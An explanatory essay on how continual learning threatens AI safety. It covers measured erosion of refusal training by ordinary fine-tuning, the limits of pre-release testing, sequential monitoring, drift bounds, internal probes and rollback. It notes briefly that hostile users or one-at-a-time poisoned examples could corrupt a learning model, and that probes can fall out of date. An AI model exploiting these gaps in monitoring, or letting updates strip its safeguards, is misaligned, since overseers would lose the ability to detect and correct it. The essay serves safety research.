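Developers usually give a chatbot its safety training near the end, so there is little later training that could weaken it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) calls this the last-mover advantage. A model that kept learning during use would lose this advantage, because its users would be training it last.

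In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how much ordinary training can undo a model's safety. They trained a small chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on medical questions, then on legal reasoning and finally on code, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how free of bias it is.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety | Medicine, law and code | General knowledge |
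|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| After ordinary training | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| With 10 per cent safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| With SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

A developer who tracked only the last two columns would have thought the ordinary training had succeeded. Mixing in safety examples recovered less than half of the lost safety. A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with ordinary training.

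SafeAnchor looks for the directions in which a change to the weights would most affect safe answers, and removes most of each update's movement along them. If an update would move the weights 3 units in a harmless direction and 4 in a safety-related one, the strictest version keeps the 3 and drops the 4. Side effects can still build up, so after the model trains on each subject, the software tests it with 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5 per cent of its original value, the model is given brief safety training. This extra training took place in 3 of 15 stages.

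Other experiments have had similar results. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training two small models on harmless mathematics, code or film-review data made them easier to trick into harmful answers, and that adding harmful examples made this worse. Training can also have odd side effects that a safety test is unlikely to check for. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often because its developer had rewarded a "Nerdy" personality.

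These results come from deliberate training sessions, mostly on small, older models. They show that harmless data can weaken safety training, but not how quickly a current model would deteriorate as it learned from customers. The developer could also keep repeating the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a little "character training" every day before the model goes back into service.

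### Whether leading laboratories do this yet

No leading laboratory is known to offer a general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. Wilf-Townsend found none in December 2025, but named Cursor's autocomplete model, which its maker updated several times a day, as a partial exception. In June 2026 Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of whom work at a leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, still described current language models as "largely static" because of catastrophic forgetting (*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*).

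Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if a model learned from every user's feedback, hostile users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

Research is moving quickly. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, published in November 2026, describes experiments in which a language model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself. A laboratory could be doing similar work privately, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

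### The case against freezing

A frozen model can become unsafe too, because its situation can change after deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, list four reasons why a system's situation will change: its own actions affect the world, outside conditions shift, its owners change their goals, and things happen that never came up in training. They argue that a system should keep learning in use if its world is too complex to master beforehand and it still receives a trustworthy reward signal.

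In 2021, Lyft began to match drivers with passengers using a system that learned from rides as they happened. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft credited the system with millions of extra rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

In one small simulation, a program had to swing a rod upright and keep it there while the rod's hinge rusted. Researchers saved copies of the program every 30,000 steps and ran them without further learning. The later copies did as well as the program that kept learning when the hinge was clean, but they failed when it was rusting because they had never learned to push hard enough.

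The simulation is convincing about rust, but its reward is exact and a dropped rod hurts nobody. Behdin and colleagues also count click rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. These signals are reliable for what they measure, but a programmer can accept a coding model's suggestion without noticing that it contains a security hole.

The argument is also compatible with freezing a model between releases. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of adaptation, but object that people have to decide when to retrain and that performance declines in the meantime. The dispute is therefore about whether somebody should be able to reject an update before it takes effect, and what is lost by waiting.

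Suppose a frozen service gives one more bad answer a day for each full week since its last update. If its operator releases a thoroughly tested version every four weeks, the extra bad answers come to 0, 7, 14 and 21 in successive weeks, or 42 in total. Daily untested updates would prevent all 42, but if one update in 100 is faulty and causes 500 bad answers before anyone reverses it, 28 updates would cause 140 on average, so the slower cycle is safer in this example.

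If the world changes five times as fast, the frozen service gives 210 extra bad answers and daily updates are safer. Daily updates are also safer at the original speed if monitoring stops each faulty update after 100 bad answers, which lowers their average to 28. So an operator needs to know how fast the frozen service gets worse, how often updates go wrong, and how much harm a faulty update does before somebody stops it, including whether that harm can be reversed, because counting bad answers isn't enough if it can't.

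The two sides also tend to have different systems in mind. Lyft could judge its system by rides, waiting times and revenue. Pacchiardi and colleagues are mainly concerned with general-purpose assistants that learn separately for each user, which have far more tasks and versions to test. Someone could favour continual learning for a product like Lyft's and oppose it for an assistant that can write malware.

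### Thirty thousand trials for every version

The simplest safeguard is to test each version before release, but rare failures make this expensive. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs to run about 30,000 trials. A developer who releases a version every five hours, as Cursor at times did with Composer, would need 144,000 trials a day to test each one this thoroughly. With an update every minute, the total would be about 43 million a day.

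Stephanie Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, and testing each with 30,000 trials would take 21.6 billion trials. Even at one cent per trial, the tests would cost $216 million a day.

Thirty thousand trials are also too few to detect a modest decline. If the failure rate doubles from one to two in 10,000, the expected number of failures rises from 3 to 6. A tester who wants to keep false alarms below 5 per cent can reject only versions with 7 or more failures, and would miss the doubling about 60 per cent of the time.

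Testers can run fewer trials by concentrating on situations where failure is likely, as with staged encounters between robotaxis and school buses. Chan also suggests metamorphic tests, which change something that shouldn't affect the system's behavior and check that it doesn't. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws at night just as it does by day, and a tester can check this even after the laws change. Both methods find only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

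Releasing an update to a few users first tests it quickly in real use and exposes fewer people to its failures. If a service with 10 million uses a day sends 1 per cent of them to the new version, it gets 30,000 trials in just over seven hours. If one use in 10,000 fails, those trials would produce about three failures, compared with 1,000 a day after a full release. The operator has to stop the new version from learning during the trial, or everyone else will get a version that the first users never tried.

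Releasing a change to a small group of users first helps catch only failures that someone notices quickly. The results can also mislead if users affect one another. If Lyft gave half its passengers a new matching system, both halves would compete for the same drivers, so Lyft instead used switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems over time.

### Too many alarms

Monitoring after release has a different statistical problem, which is that false alarms add up over repeated checks. Suppose an operator runs five independent checks a day, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The daily chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. That means about seven days with false alarms in a 30-day month, and staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

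In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend methods that control false alarms across many checks, including sequential tests, which remain valid however often someone looks at the results. A simple sequential test keeps a running score. Suppose the operator accepts one failure in 10,000 uses and wants an alarm if the rate rises to one in 1,000. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, because failures are ten times as likely at the higher rate, and each success multiplies it by 0.999 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.9991.

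At the acceptable failure rate, the average multiplier is (0.0001 × 10) + (0.9999 × 0.9991) = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. A score like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of going off falsely over the system's whole life, instead of 5 per cent at every check. Two failures in the first 1,700 uses would set it off.

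To combine five checks, the operator can average their scores and keep the alarm threshold at 20. The overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5 per cent, but if only one check finds a problem, its score has to reach about 100 to trigger the alarm.

Sequential tests still need 30,000 trials to have a good chance of seeing a rare failure. Rechecking the same 1,000 uses every hour adds no information, and a version that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of getting through them without a failure. The operator can carry the score over from one version to the next without causing more false alarms, but a good record for earlier versions is no evidence about the latest one and can delay the alarm. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the score is about 0.0001, and it would take six failures in quick succession to raise it above 20.

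Someone also has to recognise each failure. Dolin and colleagues point out that in medicine the correct answer often arrives late, costs a lot to establish or never becomes known. They cite a review that found that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had plans for monitoring after release.

### Testing how the system learns

Since nobody can test every version of a personal assistant, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how it changes. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories with ordinary users, difficult users and attackers. At intervals, they would pause the learning and test each copy. They would use the results to train a monitor that predicts whether a deployed assistant is likely to become unsafe, based on its current state and what it is about to experience.

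The same arithmetic applies to simulated histories. If evaluators test 100 copies this way and none goes wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 per cent would. Among 10 million assistants, up to about 300,000 could still go wrong, and the estimate holds only if the simulated users resemble real ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two deeper obstacles. The system may be chaotic, so that two nearly identical assistants become very different after slightly different conversations. It may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that are hard to leave once the system gets close to them, and the simulations might find only the harmless attractors. Even a large number of good simulated histories therefore can't rule out danger, though a single bad one proves that it exists.

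One proposal is for developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. Contractive updates, for example, bring slightly different copies of a system closer together. If each update multiplies the difference between two copies by 0.9, only 12 per cent of it remains after 20 updates, whereas a factor of 1.1 would increase it almost sevenfold. It is not yet known whether developers can build a useful general-purpose assistant with contractive updates.

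### Limits on drift and parts that stay fixed

An operator could also require the system to stay close to the version that passed the tests. The Oxford essay calls this a drift bound and suggests retesting the system whenever it exceeds the bound. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Distance between weights is easy to calculate, but a small change to a few important weights may matter more than a large change elsewhere.

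Measuring behaviour makes more sense, but the limit on change has to be very tight to prevent rare failures. Suppose the probability of any type of answer to any request can never move by more than 1 percentage point. A dangerous answer that the tested version gave once in 10,000 times could then appear 101 times in 10,000. Keeping it to no more than 2 in 10,000 would require a limit of 0.01 percentage points, which would allow almost no learning. A sensible operator would set a tight limit for dangerous requests and a looser one for everything else. SafeAnchor does something like this by penalising changes to the model's answers on a set of safety examples, although the penalty doesn't guarantee that those changes stay within a limit.

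*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, presents a method that finds a region of possible weights in which the system provably keeps its earlier behaviour, then confines later learning to that region. So far the researchers have demonstrated it in two simple test games, crossing a frozen lake and landing a spacecraft.

Another approach is to keep the safety functions in a separate part that doesn't learn, like the speed filter on a robot. For a chatbot, this part could be a frozen classifier that checks each answer. Chan notes that probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, can check answers about as well as a second language model with a fraction of the compute.

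A probe of a model's internals can go out of date when the model changes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples weakened and moved the internal pattern associated with refusing, so a probe built for the old pattern might no longer have measured it correctly. A classifier that reads only the model's answers avoids this problem, but it may not recognise a new kind of harm that the model has learned since the classifier was trained.

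The Oxford essay suggests that such internal changes could serve as an early warning. If researchers knew which 50 features inside a model produced its refusals, they could check those after every update instead of trying endless prompts. *RefusalGuard* supports this somewhat, since the pattern weakened steadily during training. But harmful answers increased over the same training, so it isn't clear that the internal check would have given advance warning. Researchers also still lack mature tools for following such features as a model learns.

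### Logs and rollback

If these safeguards fail, the operator has to find the bad update, using a log of what the system learned from and when. The log especially helps against an attacker who feeds in harmful examples one at a time, because each may look harmless until someone reads them together. It may also contain users' private conversations, so the operator has to decide who can read it and how long to keep it.

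With saved checkpoints, engineers can quickly find the version that introduced a fault. Suppose 100 versions have gone into service since the last one known to be good, and the fault has persisted since it first appeared. An engineer can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the first bad one, and repeat, which takes at most seven tests. But if the failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, each test takes about 30,000 trials, so the search would take up to 210,000.

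The operator should act before the search ends. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a circuit breaker that pauses learning, or rolls it back, as soon as a monitor detects that the system has become unpredictable. Pausing prevents further damage to the weights but leaves the current version in use, so pausing is enough only if that version is still safe.

Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback version that can take over if the learning one misbehaves. By their own argument, a fallback frozen for a year may no longer suit the conditions it would face. The operator therefore has to keep testing the fallback on current data and replace it when it starts to fail, even if it has never been needed.
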